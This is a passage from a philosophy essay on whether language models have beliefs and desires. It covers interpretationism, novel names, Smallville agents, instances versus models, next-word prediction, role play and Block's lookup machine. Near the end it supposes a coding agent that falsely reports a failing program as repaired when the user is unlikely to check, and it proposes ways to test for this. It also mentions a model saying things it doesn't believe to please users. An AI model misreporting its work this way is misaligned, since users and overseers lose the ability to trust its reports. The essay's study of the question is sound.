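Lederman and Mahowald's other argument concerns the meaning of what models write. They start from a view they call bibliotechnism, on which language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and photocopiers, and have no attitudes. A photocopied page can refer to Shakespeare only because the author of the original page referred to him. If bibliotechnism is right, whatever a language model writes must get its meaning from people in a similar way.

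Lederman and Mahowald argue that this works even for sentences that nobody has written before. A simple program could replace the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another name from its data and produce "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because "Plato" gets its meaning from earlier uses of the name and the program preserves the structure of the original sentence. A language model does something more complicated, but it too takes its words from human text and combines them in ways that depend on that text making sense, so a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

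New names are harder to account for. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but not because anyone in the training data called him that. In a second version, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and describes the picture using those names. Nobody can have referred to those parts before, because they did not exist until the model drew them.

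The puzzle is that the following four claims each have some appeal but cannot all be true:

1. The new name refers to something.
2. A new name refers to something only if somebody intends it to.
3. No human being has the required intention.
4. The model has no intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald take the second claim from a standard theory of names by the philosopher Saul Kripke. They focus mostly on the third claim, looking for people who might supply the intention.

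One candidate is the people whose feedback developers use to turn a model into an assistant. But models without this extra training also write text that seems meaningful, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that they could also do the naming task well enough. The developers are another candidate. A very precise thermometer can display a temperature nobody has thought about, and the number has meaning because the maker intended the display to show temperatures. But suppose one team builds a language model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if the same new name referred to something only when the second team's model produced it.

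Perhaps the user intends the name to refer to whomever the model describes. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a program could feed the model random prompts, one of which happens to be the request for a new name. The answer would still seem to refer to Robespierre, though no user was involved.

That leaves the reader, which they consider the most promising option. But a reader can find a sentence in marks that the wind has blown in the sand, and those marks mean nothing. In an earlier book, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever tried to avoid this problem by choosing the interpretation that would give the reader the most knowledge. This excludes the marks in the sand, because nobody learns anything from them. But a frog could evolve to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before it rains. People could learn about the weather from its croak, even though the croak would not be the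 English word. Lederman and Mahowald say that nobody has shown how a theory of this kind could deal with the frog, but they don't claim that none could.

If the model has intentions, the problem disappears, since it can name things the way people do. We can also test the attribution of intentions by the usual criteria. If the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, it should say that Starlight died in 1794, accept "Robespierre" as a correct guess and reject "Danton".

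Lederman and Mahowald cautiously conclude that novel reference is "some evidence" for attitudes in language models, as interpretationists understand attitudes, and that interpretationists "may hold" that models have them. They also have some sympathy for giving up the first claim and saying that most of what models write is meaningful but the new names are not.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go much further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They agree that meaning requires certain intentions, but argue that language models cannot plausibly have the right ones and conclude that nothing the models write has a literal meaning. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* instead defends a view close to the thermometer reply, on which the designers' intentions can give a model's words meaning. The argument from new names to attitudes should therefore move a reader who is undecided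 about whether models have intentions, but one who already finds it obvious that they have none can deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

### Starting from ordinary conversation

Cappelen and Dever (2025) make a much bolder argument that does not rely on interpretationism. In *Going Whole Hog*, they claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, "on par with humans". They begin with what they regard as simple observations. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers Paris. It can suggest plans for a weekend there, and it acknowledges its mistake when a user points out that it has named the wrong author for a book.

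They then argue that some mental states imply others. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows something about it, and it believes what it knows. Answering a question is an action, and actions involve intentions, which in turn involve goals. So anyone who accepts that ChatGPT answers questions has good reason to accept that it also has beliefs, intentions and goals.

Unlike interpretationists, Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour only as evidence of attitudes. They compare their reasoning to concluding that Jones is a murderer after finding him standing over a corpse with a knife. The mere possibility that he is innocent is no reason to doubt his guilt. They likewise argue that philosophers' stories about mindless systems that behave just like people show only that the evidence could mislead us, and that a critic has to identify something ChatGPT lacks and show that nothing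 could have a mind without it.

Cappelen and Dever imagine a man called Adam who agrees that the chatbot Claude has correctly told him the capital of Spain, but denies that Claude knows it. They object that Adam's view makes Claude's success look like a fluke and gives him no basis for expecting it to answer other geographical questions correctly. This is close to an appeal to accuracy and power. But Adam could expect Claude to get other capitals right because its training data contained so many correct statements about them.

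The starting observations need support too, because saying that ChatGPT "understands" a question already attributes a mental state to it. Cappelen and Dever argue that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds, and estimate the success rate at well above 99 per cent. They say that even ELIZA fooled people only briefly. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know the replies came from a program lost patience after four sentences and asked to talk in person.

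That success rate comes mostly from easy cases, such as people, dogs and refrigerators. Before language models, only people could hold long conversations on almost any subject, so nobody had much practice at judging whether a fluent speaker had a mind. Cappelen and Dever recognise that we might just be good at detecting other people, which would be little help with chatbots. They answer that we also attribute mental states to fictional creatures with very different bodies. However, a story's writer decides which characters have minds, so readers cannot get it wrong. Our impression that a chatbot understands us is some evidence, but it is much weaker than the 99 per cent figure suggests.

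### A party in Smallville

A chatbot's desires are harder to identify than its beliefs, because it mostly responds to requests. *AI Wellbeing* doubts that a language model by itself has desires stable enough to make it an agent. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine models' internal representations and their dispositions to act separately. They argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation but don't find the evidence decisive overall.

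*AI Wellbeing* makes a stronger case for what it calls language agents, in which ordinary software gives a language model a memory and the ability to plan. Its main example is a group of characters that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. As the character moves around the town, the software records the character's observations as English sentences in a file. The language model rates the importance of these memories, draws general conclusions from them, and uses the relevant ones to write a plan for the day, which it can revise if something unexpected happens.

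One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. According to *AI Wellbeing*, this character met every resident of Smallville, invited them all, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions in its plans. Like the actions of Bennett's hunting animal, the character's many conversations that day would have little in common without the goal, and it would be hard to explain why a party gradually took shape.

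To predict the invitations, we have to think about what someone who wanted to hold a party would do. This is true even though somebody typed the goal into the character's description and the software keeps giving the language model a sentence about a party. An explanation based only on that sentence therefore depends on the attitude explanation for its predictions. A critic could answer that we only need to know how a story about a party planner would go, and in that case the dispute is about whether the system is playing a role.

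*AI Wellbeing* concludes that every viable version of interpretationism implies that language agents have beliefs and desires, but it adds a condition to exclude puppets. Even an interpretationist would probably not say that a marionette has beliefs, however complex its behavior. The proposed reason is that we explain each of its movements by what the puppeteer thinks about that movement. The condition also excludes the characters in a novel, because the novelist decides what each of them will do. The Smallville character meets the condition if no person decided whom it should talk to and what it should say.

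The condition causes a problem if the language model has attitudes of its own, as Lederman and Mahowald suggest it may. The model decides what the character will do next by working out what someone with its memories and goals would do, much as the novelist does. The model would then be the puppeteer, and the character would have no beliefs or desires. *AI Wellbeing* can avoid this result by counting the language model as part of the character. It compares the model to the character's cerebral cortex, and we don't think of a person as a puppet of her own cortex. But the philosopher Patrick Butlin, in a paper listed on PhilPeople, replies that it is not obvious that language agents are agents at all.

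### The model or the instance

The Smallville character has a memory file that connects everything it does over several days. An ordinary chatbot may have only the text of the current conversation, so it is less clear what the beliefs and desires belong to. In *Claude's Right to Die?*, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) argue that the beliefs and desires belong to the instance, not the model. They were responding to a decision by Anthropic, Claude's developer, to let Claude end conversations that seemed to distress it.

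Goldstein and Lederman contrast two ways of thinking about a chatbot with thousands of users. It could be like the single artificial agent in the film *Her*, which has thousands of conversations at once. Or it could be like thousands of copies of one brain, put into different bodies that then go their separate ways. Goldstein and Lederman think today's chatbots are more like the copied brains, for three reasons. Instances of a model don't share information with each other. They can also compete. When researchers had language models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other, they found that the models competed ruthlessly. And with different prompts, one instance may behave like a thoughtful research assistant and another like a political zealot.

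The lack of shared information is the best of these reasons, and it fits the three criteria well. If one user tells Claude that she is allergic to nuts, an interpreter who treats the model as a single believer will wrongly expect it to avoid nuts in the recipes it gives to everyone else. Attributing the belief only to her instance gives the right prediction. But this reason applies only while the instances are separate. If the software gave them a shared memory file, it would be much more natural to treat them as one agent, as with the many separate uses of the language model that make up one Smallville character.

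The competition is weaker evidence that instances are separate agents. Goldstein and Lederman say that the players included models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Even if each company's model were a single agent, we would expect it to compete with the others, so only games between instances of the same model bear on the question. People also behave very differently at work and at a football match, so the difference between the assistant and the zealot is evidence that they are separate believers only if it extends to most of what they say and do.

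The criteria also don't favour the instance for every belief. It is easier to attribute the belief that Paris is the capital of France to the model once than to each of a million conversations separately. Goldstein and Lederman look for something with a coherent and continuous set of beliefs and desires because they want to know what could have interests of its own. Someone who only wants to predict what a chatbot will say doesn't have to choose between the model and the instance.

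Goldstein and Lederman argue that an instance could have beliefs even if computers in different places process different parts of the same conversation. If we discovered that we were living in a computer simulation, and that our thoughts depended on scattered bursts of computation, they say we would not conclude that there were no people. They favour the theory that a person continues to exist as long as her psychological states are continuous enough. On this theory, a chatbot instance usually lasts for one conversation.

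### A conversation that splits in two

Copying a conversation makes it harder to say how long an instance lasts. Suppose a user tells an instance that her flight leaves at nine, then copies the conversation. She writes in one copy that the airline has moved the flight to noon, and in the other that the airline has cancelled it. When she asks what to do next, the first copy tells her when to leave for the airport and the second helps her find another flight.

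If we treated the two copies as one believer, we would have to say that it believes both that the flight leaves at noon and that there is no flight, and we couldn't predict either reply. We can easily predict both replies by attributing one belief to each copy. The criteria therefore support Goldstein and Lederman's view that there are separate believers once the conversations differ. Before the user adds anything new, however, the same attributions work equally well for both copies, so we would predict the same behaviour whether we counted one believer or two.

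It is also unclear what happened to the original instance. Both copies continue its beliefs and desires equally well, but they can't both be identical to it, because they are not identical to each other. We could say that the original stopped existing when the user made the copy. Goldstein and Lederman lean towards this answer in a related case, where a user returns to an earlier point in a conversation and continues from there. They point out that many people would not consider being returned to their 2015 selves a way of surviving. But that user discards part of the conversation, while here both copies keep all of it. We could instead say that there were two instances from the beginning, which shared the first part of their conversation.

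These answers all lead to the same predictions about what each copy will write, so we can't use accuracy, power and tractability to choose between them. The choice hardly matters for working out what the copies believe about the flight, but Goldstein and Lederman want to know whether ending a conversation ends a life. To answer that, they need a theory of survival as well as an account of belief.

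## The case that a non-mental explanation does better

Under Lederman and Mahowald's rule, whether an explanation is good enough may depend on the alternatives. Some critics accept this and argue that other explanations of a model's behaviour are better than beliefs and desires. The three main alternatives they offer are that the model predicts the next word, that it passes on what people have written, as a library does, and that it plays a role. To be better by the three criteria, an alternative has to predict the same behaviour in roughly the same detail, and do so more accurately, in more circumstances or with less effort.

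### The claim that a model only predicts words

Suppose a user asks who wrote *Middlemarch* and a chatbot answers "George Eliot". A critic may say that these words are the most likely continuation of the question, and that the model has no view about who wrote the novel. After all, developers train language models to predict the next token.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call this inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it wrongly treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, but it doesn't follow that reproducing is all that people do. This reply shows only that a next-word predictor could have beliefs, not that attributing beliefs to it gives better predictions.

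In an informal experiment described in *What are large language models doing?*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the wedding of the French novelist Balzac. The model answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then denied that he had been in Rome on his wedding day, placed his bride in Berdychiv too, and recommended the town to an imaginary admirer who wanted to see where her favourite author had married. Someone who attributed to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv could have predicted the gist of these answers, but someone who knew only that it had learned to continue conversations appropriately could not. Frankish compares the second person to someone using a chatbot trained on a language she can't read, who can expect suitable replies but has no idea what they will be.

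Attributing to the model the goal of predicting words might make the next-word explanation more specific, but we would also have to attribute detailed beliefs about which words follow which in every context. Frankish thinks this would be far too fine-grained to be useful. A critic might instead predict "Berdychiv" by asking how a consistent text about Balzac would continue. She would then have to keep track of what the text says about him and what follows from it, which is much the same reasoning as before. The belief was limited, though, since in another trial ChatGPT said that Balzac had married in Paris.

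### What next-word prediction says about ciphers

The next-word explanation predicts mistakes much better. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out where language models should fail from the task that shaped them, predicting the next word. They predicted that models would be more accurate when the task, the correct answer or the input was probable text, even if the task had only one right answer and involved no chance. Biologists reason similarly about Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year and have better spatial memory than related birds that depend less on stored food.

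One of their tasks was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". Decoding a message means moving every letter back by the same number of places, so it shouldn't matter how likely the original sentence was.

Bayes' theorem shows why it could matter to a system that decodes imperfectly:

P(sentence | ciphertext) ∝ P(ciphertext | sentence) × P(sentence)

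Here P(ciphertext | sentence) measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and P(sentence) measures how common that sentence is. If a system applies the cipher perfectly, every wrong sentence has a fit of zero, so how common it is makes no difference. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that the right sentence fits only ten times better than a wrong one that is a hundred times more common. The wrong sentence is then ten times more probable than the right one.

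McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found robust evidence for their predictions. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What varied | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Decode a shift cipher | Correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
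| Encode with a shift of 13 | Input sentence | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. With a shift of 12, which is over a hundred times rarer in internet text, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." If GPT-4 wanted to decode the message and knew how, it should have succeeded both times. If it wanted to but didn't know how, we might expect gibberish or an admission of failure. The next-word explanation predicts a wrong answer that still reads like ordinary English.

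The next-word explanation succeeds in predicting how often GPT-4 will go wrong, but it doesn't predict what GPT-4 will write. Suppose an observer has to predict GPT-4's exact answers in the word-reversal task, where half of the correct answers are probable sentences. If she assumes that the model understands the instruction and will carry it out, she will be right 75 per cent of the time. The next-word explanation doesn't provide her with any alternative answers, but she can use it to decide when not to make a prediction. If she makes predictions only for the probable sentences, her accuracy rises to 97 per cent and her power falls by half. For the cipher, the same strategy raises her accuracy only from 32 to 51 per cent, so the assumption that GPT-4 knows how to decode it is a poor explanation even when the correct answers are probable sentences.

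McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the models would make mistakes. They also considered only the models' training to predict the next word, conjecturing that later training matters less because it is much shorter. That conjecture is less secure for newer systems that developers train to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, which Millière and Buckner call large reasoning models. These models consistently do better than ordinary language models on reasoning tasks, and can solve some multi-step problems that a network can't solve in one pass.

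Decoding a message letter by letter takes several steps, so we should not expect the figures of 51 and 13 per cent to hold for the reasoning models of 2026. But a model could improve on both probable and improbable sentences and still do better on the probable ones. An interpreter also cannot simply read a model's beliefs off its written reasoning, because Millière and Buckner report evidence that whether the reasoning is valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

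### Parrots and shortcuts

Critics who stress next-word prediction often call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. On this view, models reproduce patterns from their training data in sophisticated ways but don't represent or reason about the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that human thought also involves a lot of pattern learning. They add that models have gained abilities nobody specifically trained them for, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and that researchers have found structured representations inside them.

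Their most useful reply for an interpretationist is that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. For example, some grasp of physics helps in predicting the next word in a physics textbook. If so, the two explanations are compatible, because training explains how the model came to have its beliefs, much as schooling explains how a student came to have hers. However, this reply defends only the claim that models represent the world, which a system could do without having desires or plans.

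A related challenge is that models memorise a huge number of answers and use shallow shortcuts to extend them to new questions. Goldstein and Levinstein answer with an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a network to do modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. At first the network got every training example right but did badly on new ones, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. After 10,000 rounds of training it did well on the new ones too. It had learned a general method and then discarded what it had memorised. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on moves from the board game Othello but left out all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The model did just as well in the games that had been left out.

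Both experiments used networks trained on a single formal task. They show that a network can progress from memorised answers to a general method, but not that a chatbot has done so for any particular skill. GPT-4's performance on ciphers suggests that it had not learned a general method for them, since such a method would work as well for a shift of 12 as for a shift of 13. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention later research suggesting that the Othello model relies on thousands of narrow rules instead of a few simple principles. They say this may make its behaviour "less psychological". This is less of a worry for an interpretationist, because nobody could easily predict a move from thousands of rules, and it may still be better to assume that the model knows where the pieces are.

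### What a library would predict

Bibliotechnism's comparison of language models with libraries suggests a different non-mental explanation of their behaviour, for which Goldstein and Levinstein refer readers to the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this account, what a model can do depends on what people have written and how often. A model should do well on familiar problems and badly on unfamiliar ones that are no harder. Where writers disagree, its answers should depend on whose writing the question resembles.

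McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, and it correctly answered 622.4. When they asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The two calculations are about equally difficult, but the first is more familiar because it uses the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which appears all over the internet. If we explained the first answer by saying that GPT-4 knows how to multiply and add, we would expect it to get the second one right as well.

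In another example from Millière and Buckner, models that solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on variations of the old trick question about whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier. Asked about one kilogram of metal and two kilograms of feathers, a model that follows the familiar text will say that they weigh the same, whereas one that understood the question would choose the feathers.

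But you can't find an answer in a library if none of its books cover the question. Millière and Buckner point out that language models demonstrably write things that are not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. They are therefore unlike Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant database of possible exchanges. There is no book on where Frankish's imaginary Balzac admirer should go on holiday. To predict the model's answer, we also need an account of how it selects and combines what people have written. If that account is that the model does what someone who understood the question would do, it relies on the kind of mental explanation it was meant to replace.

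A more careful critic can say that models succeed on problems similar to their training examples and become unreliable on less similar ones. This is a good explanation only if we can measure similarity beforehand. The frequency of a task in internet text is one such measure, and it worked well for the ciphers. Nobody has an equally simple measure for a long conversation about a user's family or work.

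### How many failures are too many

Some experimental evidence supports Lederman and Mahowald's comparison between a model's mistakes and people's slips of the tongue. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. For example, someone may accept "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because roses are flowers. According to Millière and Buckner, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that language models have the same bias, and are less confident about the problems that take people longer. GPT-4's plausible but wrong decoding looks like an extreme case of this tendency, so the effect of probability on its answers does not by itself rule out beliefs.

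It also matters what a person does after a slip. If someone calls her sister by her daughter's name and we point it out, she corrects herself and carries on as we would expect of someone who knows them both. We can test a model the same way by asking it to check its decoded message letter by letter. If it finds the mistake and then uses the correct sentence consistently, the failure was local. If it defends the wrong sentence and then accepts whatever alternative the user suggests, it helps little to attribute any belief about the message to it.

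We can also use the word-reversal results to see how the number of failures depends on which cases we count. If a proportion *q* of the correct answers are improbable sentences, the observer who always expects GPT-4 to follow the instruction will have an accuracy of:

0.97 × (1 − *q*) + 0.53 × *q*

This comes to about 95 per cent when 5 per cent of the sentences are improbable, and 75 per cent when half are. An interpretationist can't count only the requests that users usually make, because power also depends on circumstances that never occur.

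It is more reasonable to list the exceptions in advance, as we do with people, and look at what remains. McCoy and colleagues' work helps interpretationists by identifying many of the exceptions. The list is too long if a rival explanation covers the remaining cases just as accurately and easily. For ELIZA, the therapist program, keyword rules cover almost everything that remains. For GPT-4, we would have to exclude unusual ciphers and rare variants of familiar tasks, but most ordinary conversation would remain.

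### Role play and who has the beliefs

When a user asks a chatbot to talk like a pirate, we can predict its replies by asking what a pirate would say, but we don't conclude that the chatbot believes it owns a ship. A critic can say that the helpful assistant is just another role. Unlike a simple attitude explanation, this account predicts that a change of instructions may replace a whole set of apparent beliefs at once. Suppose a chatbot has been arguing that the Earth is flat, and the user tells it to stop acting and help her revise for a geography exam. It should now tell her that the Earth is round if it was playing a role, but keep telling her that it is flat if it believed what it had been writing.

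To make this prediction, we have to assume not only the role but also that whatever plays it has stable information about the Earth, much as an actor knows that his dagger is fake. The role-play explanation would then still involve a belief, held by the player rather than the character.

Frankish develops an explanation of this kind, in which language models play a "chat game". A single player receives text from an unknown source and has to give an informative, truthful, relevant and clear reply. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for instance by asking for fiction. The player has an enormous number of beliefs but only one basic desire, to play the game. Frankish therefore calls models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means related to desire.

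Frankish gives two reasons for attributing only this desire. A model has no needs that it could satisfy by informing or comforting anyone, and adding such desires wouldn't improve our predictions. The first reason is weak, because a chess computer doesn't need to play chess either, and he is willing to say that it wants to. The second is better, because if a chatbot only writes text, we will usually expect the same reply whether we assume it wants to help the user or to make helpful-sounding moves in a game.

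Fictionalism, by contrast, attributes no beliefs or desires to the system. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot is a fictional character and that the text on the screen is a prop, like a doll that stands for a baby in a children's game. The user, not the software, does the pretending. Someone who asks Siri when a film starts pretends that Siri answers her. She can still learn the right time, because the software reliably produces the right text, as a calculator does.

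Mallory's main example is Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who tried out ELIZA and soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took such reactions as a sign of delusion. Mallory replies that if the secretary had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. It is more plausible that she got involved like a theatregoer who cries over a character's death.

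This is a good argument about the secretary, but it explains what users do, not what chatbots write. Unlike a child, who decides what her doll wants, a chatbot's user often has no idea what reply she will get. Fictionalists therefore need a further explanation of the text. Mallory acknowledges that his account distinguishes modern models from simple *n*-gram models only in that the modern ones make more convincing characters. The difference between these models is crucial for interpretationists, because they have no reason to attribute beliefs to an *n*-gram model.

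There is also some evidence that many users aren't pretending. Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67 per cent of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and more frequent users were more likely to do so. Respondents may not have held this view very firmly, though, and consciousness is different from belief.

Even if every user were only pretending that a chatbot has beliefs and desires, it could still have them. A boy can pretend that there is a burglar downstairs when, unknown to him, there is one. If pretending that a chatbot has certain beliefs lets us predict its behaviour accurately, easily and in many circumstances, interpretationism implies that it has those beliefs. To avoid this conclusion, a fictionalist has to either reject interpretationism or show that the predictions are not good enough.

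### Models that can act

All three rivals are most convincing for a bare model that only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein think even such a model can do enough to count as having desires, because we can easily imagine a person whose whole life consists of sending and receiving text, and nobody would deny that this person had beliefs and desires. They also discuss models playing economic games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers after it had been the responder. The GPT-4 version's offers didn't change, but it tended to ask for less as the responder after it had been the proposer.

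Goldstein and Levinstein think such behaviour suggests, but does not establish, the rich plans that beliefs and desires require. Their caution seems right. The two versions reacted differently to their earlier roles, and an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires would be more impressive if we could have used it to predict how each would react.

Agents that write software provide stronger evidence. They divide a large goal into smaller ones, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Such an agent seems to have beliefs about the code, a desire to do what the user asked, and an intention to follow its plan, which it often writes out as a list. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the agent's goals come from the user, that it starts each session without memories of earlier ones, and that its behaviour reflects several kinds of training and instructions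 with no clear order of priority.

It shouldn't trouble an interpretationist that the agent's goals come from someone else, since employees get many of their goals that way too. The lack of memory shouldn't either, since a belief that lasts for an hour is still a belief. The lack of a clear order among the agent's goals is more serious. If a small change in the prompt leads the agent to pursue something quite different, we can't use its supposed desire to predict much. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this kind of instability potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models.

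They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own goals, or the varied behaviour may all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, with the model sometimes saying things it doesn't believe. Almost anything a chatbot writes could be an attempt to please someone, so the second reply is a powerful explanation only if we say beforehand what this user would like and what the model would do to provide it.

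Millière and Buckner are also cautious. They report Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. They think many systems built on language models arguably meet this standard, but that most lack desires in a fuller sense, because designers specify their goals and the systems don't develop an integrated set of their own. They conclude that the systems are still more like passive tools than actors that take initiative. An interpretationist could agree and still attribute a desire to an agent that acts only when asked, if the desire predicts how it will overcome obstacles.

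Tool use also weakens Frankish's case for a single desire. He considers the objection that we could interpret people, too, as merely playing the chat game, and replies that what people say fits with much of their other behaviour, which we can explain only by attributing many more desires to them. By the same reasoning, an agent that changes files and runs programs gives us grounds for attributing more desires to it than to a chatbot.

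Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails a test. If the agent only wants to play the chat game well, a convincing report that the program now works might serve as well as a repair, at least when the user is unlikely to check. If it wants the program to work, it should keep looking for the fault even when a false report would be easier. We can test these hypotheses by running the task many times and varying how hard the repair is and how likely the user is to check. If the agent often wrote false reports when nobody was likely to check, we would have reason to doubt that it wanted to repair the program. But we might then explain its behaviour by a desire for the user's approval, which is also an attitude.

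## The case that meeting the criteria is not enough

Some philosophers think a system could do very well on accuracy, power and tractability and still have no beliefs or desires, because it also matters how the system produces its behaviour. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. By contrast, a critic who says that a chatbot only predicts words may still accept that it would have beliefs if attributing them to it gave good enough predictions.

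### A machine that looks up every reply

Block gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being clever. He claimed that two systems could behave exactly alike in all actual and possible circumstances, even though one was fully intelligent and the other had no intelligence at all.

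Block began by looking for the best definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour alone. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But a judge might reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, and a mindless program might fool her, as ELIZA fooled some of its users. Block therefore dropped the judge and supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without using mental terms. This conceded a lot, because even ordinary descriptions of behaviour often involve the mind. Block pointed out elsewhere that the same movements could be throwing something or dancing to get ants off.

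Under the improved definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of messages, including those never sent. Block wrote "capacity" so that the definition would also cover someone who is paralysed or has a reason to seem stupid. Any system that meets it should also do well on accuracy and power, at least in conversation, because we can predict its replies by asking what a sensible person would say.

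The usual counterexamples to behaviourism don't refute this definition. A perfect actor could show every sign of pain without being in pain, but it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Block therefore invented a different kind of counterexample, Blockhead.

Block imagined a machine whose programmers write out every possible typed conversation of up to an hour and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types a message, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that message and types the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, since the programmers had done all the thinking.

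Block did not require a machine to work as people do. Suppose we trade with Martians, read their journals and enjoy their films, and then discover that their psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. Block thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they are not intelligent. His argument rules out only one of the many ways to produce sensible replies.

### The lookup machine and the three criteria

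Suppose we tell Blockhead that Lu is a professor of French history. If we attribute that belief to the machine, we can make the same easy predictions as we did for a language model. These predictions are mostly correct, and they cover any conversation of up to an hour. The attitude explanation therefore does about as well on the three criteria as it would for a person at a keyboard.

The obvious rival explanation is the table of conversations, which is perfectly accurate and covers exactly the same cases. But consider how big it would have to be. If the judge can choose between *n* messages at each turn, and the conversation has *k* turns, the table needs a reply for every possible sequence of messages:

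*n* + *n*² + … + *n*ᵏ

With only 1,000 possible messages and 30 turns, Blockhead's table would contain slightly more than 10⁹⁰ replies, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody could store this table or find the right line in it, so nobody could use it to predict Blockhead's replies. The description "it looks up its replies" is easy to remember, but it doesn't help anyone predict them either. ELIZA didn't qualify as having beliefs because anyone with the script could quickly work out its replies, and that reason doesn't apply to Blockhead. Lederman and Mahowald's rule therefore seems to imply that Blockhead has beliefs.

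Bennett's stricter test gives the same result. He withholds attitudes from a system if a single mechanistic generalisation covers the same behaviour as the attitude explanation. Blockhead always searches its table in the same way, but its inputs and outputs are linked only by an enormous list of separate connections, so no single mechanistic generalisation covers its behaviour.

An interpretationist could try to exclude Blockhead as a kind of puppet. *AI Wellbeing* denies beliefs to marionettes and characters in novels because somebody else decides what each of them will do, and Blockhead's programmers likewise chose every reply. This argument excludes the machine as Block described it, but not a machine whose identical table was produced by a freak accident. That machine would work in the same way and give the same replies without a puppeteer. Anyone who agreed with Block about the original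 machine would hardly think this one was more intelligent.

### Replies to Block

The simplest reply is to accept that Blockhead has beliefs. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot behaved in just the ways essential to a speaker, we could attribute knowledge of a language to it "with as much right as to a human speaker", however it worked inside. Lederman and Mahowald's point that attitudes don't require much intelligence gives this reply little support, because Block's "intelligence" includes any thought or reason at all. If he is right that the machine has none, it is hard to see how it could have beliefs, so an interpretationist who gives this reply has to say that Block's judgment about the machine is wrong.

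*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Blockhead does lack intelligence, but because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If so, interpretationists could agree with Block about the machine and still judge systems by what they do. But it is hard to find the flaw in Blockhead's behaviour. It stops after an hour, but a bigger lookup table would last for a day or a lifetime, and people don't talk for ever either. It can't comment on the weather outside the window, but neither can a person in a closed room. If a flaw disappears when we make the table bigger, it can't explain why a lookup machine of any size would lack intelligence.

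Dennett replies that such a machine is physically impossible. He thinks a finite system, such as a brain, can behave flexibly only if it is well organised, because it has no room to store a separate response to every situation. So in practice, nobody who attributes beliefs on the basis of rich behaviour will ever mistakenly attribute them to a lookup table.

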